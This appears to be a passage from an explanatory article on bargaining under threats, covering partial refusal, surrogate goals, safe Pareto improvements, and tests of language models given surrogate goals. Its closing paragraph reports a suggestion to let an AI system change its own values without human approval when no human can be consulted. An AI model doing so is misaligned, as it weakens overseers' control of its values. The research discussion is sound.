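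pd − (1 − p)c < 0, or equivalently p < c/(c + d).

The table shows this limit for a demand of $1,000 and a harm of $1,000,000. The last column gives the average loss for a target who follows the policy at the limit and receives a threat anyway.

| Threatener's cost of carrying out the threat | Target must pay with probability below | Target's average loss if threatened anyway |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | 99.9% | About $2,000 |
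| $10,000 | 90.9% | About $92,000 |
| $1,000 | 50% | About $500,000 |
| $10 | 1% | About $990,000 |
| $0 | Must always refuse | $1,000,000 |

Partial refusal also reduces the conflict between what is best before the threat and what is best after it. In the first row (Mechanical Blackmail), once the letter has arrived, always refusing costs $999,000 more than paying, while partial refusal costs only about $1,000 more. The target still has a reason to abandon its policy and pay, but a much weaker one. When c is near zero, there is almost no room for compromise.

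The formula assumes that the threatener knows p, cares only about its average gain and carries out every threat that the target refuses. If it carries out only 2 per cent of them, a refusal costs it 0.02c on average, and with c at $1,000,000 the limit on p falls from 99.9 to about 95 per cent. The formula also assumes that the threatener cannot predict the random draw. Otherwise, it could threaten the target only when the draw favours paying. The formula leaves out anything the threatener gains from a refused demand, such as publicity.

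The target also has to know c, which gives the threatener a reason to exaggerate it. A blackmailer who would lose $1,000 by publishing but convinces the target that the loss would be $1,000,000 gets paid 99.9 per cent of the time. Samin advises a target who knows nothing about the threatener's payoffs not to pay at all.

Repeated offers cause another problem if the responder in the Ultimatum game will accept a fair offer after refusing an unfair one. The proposer can ask for $9 first, which she accepts about half the time, and offer $5 each if she refuses. He then averages about $7. Samin suggests refusing every early offer and choosing at random only when the other side makes its final one. A reader objects that people sometimes improve an offer for honest reasons, such as learning that their alternatives are worse than they thought. The responder may not be able to tell this from a bargaining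 tactic.

### Surrogate goals

Partial refusal makes threats less profitable, whereas a surrogate goal makes them less harmful when the target refuses. Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term a year later, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Bob lets an AI agent make some of his business decisions. Alice threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking his business unless he leaves the local market. But Bob has already instructed his agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the adverts. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. This costs her the same and is just as likely to work, but if the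 agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing.

If the adverts would cost Bob $50,000 and his agent refuses one threat in five, the surrogate goal saves him an average of $10,000 per threat. Alice is no worse off, whereas a commitment never to pay would deprive her of whatever she might have gained.

Alice has no reason to switch, though, because both threats work equally well. Bob could give her one by making his agent slightly less willing to give in to the original threat. But if she ignores the surrogate goal, perhaps through incompetence, he has changed how his agent responds to real threats. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017) points out that if she thinks the surrogate goal is a ruse, she would threaten the original goal, which the agent still cares about, so Bob would be no worse off.

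Surrogate goals are also time-inconsistent. Once Alice has threatened to burn her money, Bob would like his agent to refuse, because the burning doesn't hurt him. Alice can foresee this, so she will threaten the surrogate goal only if she believes that Bob can't or won't overrule the agent.

### Safe Pareto improvements

In 2022, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer developed a more general idea, the safe Pareto improvement. DiGiovanni describes it as a change in how agents bargain that makes all of them better off, whatever their original strategies were. The agents don't have to agree on what is fair, so this avoids the disagreement in the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky example.

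A surrogate goal is one kind of safe Pareto improvement, and renegotiation is another. DiGiovanni imagines two AI systems that each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of some resource before either can check what the other has done. Under renegotiation, they keep these demands but arrange in advance what to do if the demands clash. For instance, they could simulate a war and honour the result instead of fighting a real one.

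*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), by DiGiovanni and colleagues, studies programs that renegotiate in this way. It gives conditions under which each agent would choose to renegotiate and do no worse than if it had fully conceded to the other's demand. In the example, each system would get at least the 40 per cent that the other's demand leaves it.

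The main danger is that making conflict less harmful encourages everyone to demand more. An agent may therefore insist that its counterpart make the same demands whether or not the agent takes part. This might not be enough, because a system could meet that condition by demanding 60 per cent from everyone, expecting most others to take part, when it would have demanded only 50 per cent from someone it knew would not take part. Researchers disagree about whether to rule this out too.

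Agents might also prefer different safe Pareto improvements and have to bargain over which to use. The 2024 results assume that agents commit independently and can verify how each other's programs would have responded to different commitments. DiGiovanni thinks the first assumption may be unnecessary and is looking for versions of the results that don't need the second. Surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments. An agent that has already made a commitment in a race to commit first may therefore be unable to use one.

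None of this stops threats from succeeding. Alice can still drive Bob out of the market, but if Bob has a surrogate goal, she does it by threatening to do something harmless.

### Tests with language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could respond to surrogate threats as they respond to ordinary ones. They built 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat, an equally expensive surrogate threat to burn money, and a pointless threat, such as one to spend the money on pineapple pizzas. They measured how often a model gave in to each.

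Some models seemed inclined never to give in to threats, which would have made the test trivial. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to ordinary ones. The researchers wrote longer instructions to correct both problems, so the results don't show how these models respond to threats by default.

They compared four ways of giving a model a surrogate goal:

- explaining the goal in the prompt
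- fine-tuning the model on examples of the desired responses
- asking the model, in three separate contexts, to detect a surrogate threat, translate it into an ordinary one and respond to the translation
- using the same three steps with a model fine-tuned for translation

Fine-tuning matched the responses most closely, with the three-step method close behind. Simple prompting did much worse. The three-step method keeps the model from knowing that the threat is harmless to its user when it decides. A model that knew this might refuse, as Bob would want to.

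The researchers also used 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn without a threat, to check whether models would start protecting money for its own sake. The three-step method changed behaviour by about 1 to 5 per cent, compared with about 9 per cent for fine-tuning. Simple prompting changed it by slightly over 5 per cent when models reasoned before answering, and by more than 10 per cent when they didn't. The researchers favour the three-step method overall because it had the fewest side effects.

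The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which were several generations old by 2026. GPT-3.5 often refused to translate threats, leaving usable three-step results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. The tests also had no live threatener, so they show that a model can treat two threats alike, but not that an opponent would believe this and choose the harmless threat. The researchers suggest measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat.

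The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reports that the centre has begun testing how willing models are to make commitments that would accidentally rule out safe Pareto improvements. It is also building a benchmark of how well models reason about these improvements. DiGiovanni's informal impression is that current models are mostly poor at such reasoning.

Developers could make the same mistake. DiGiovanni gives the example of a rule that forbids an AI system from changing its values without human approval. The rule is a sensible precaution, but it would prevent the system from adopting a surrogate goal if nobody were available to approve it. He suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system can't consult a human.
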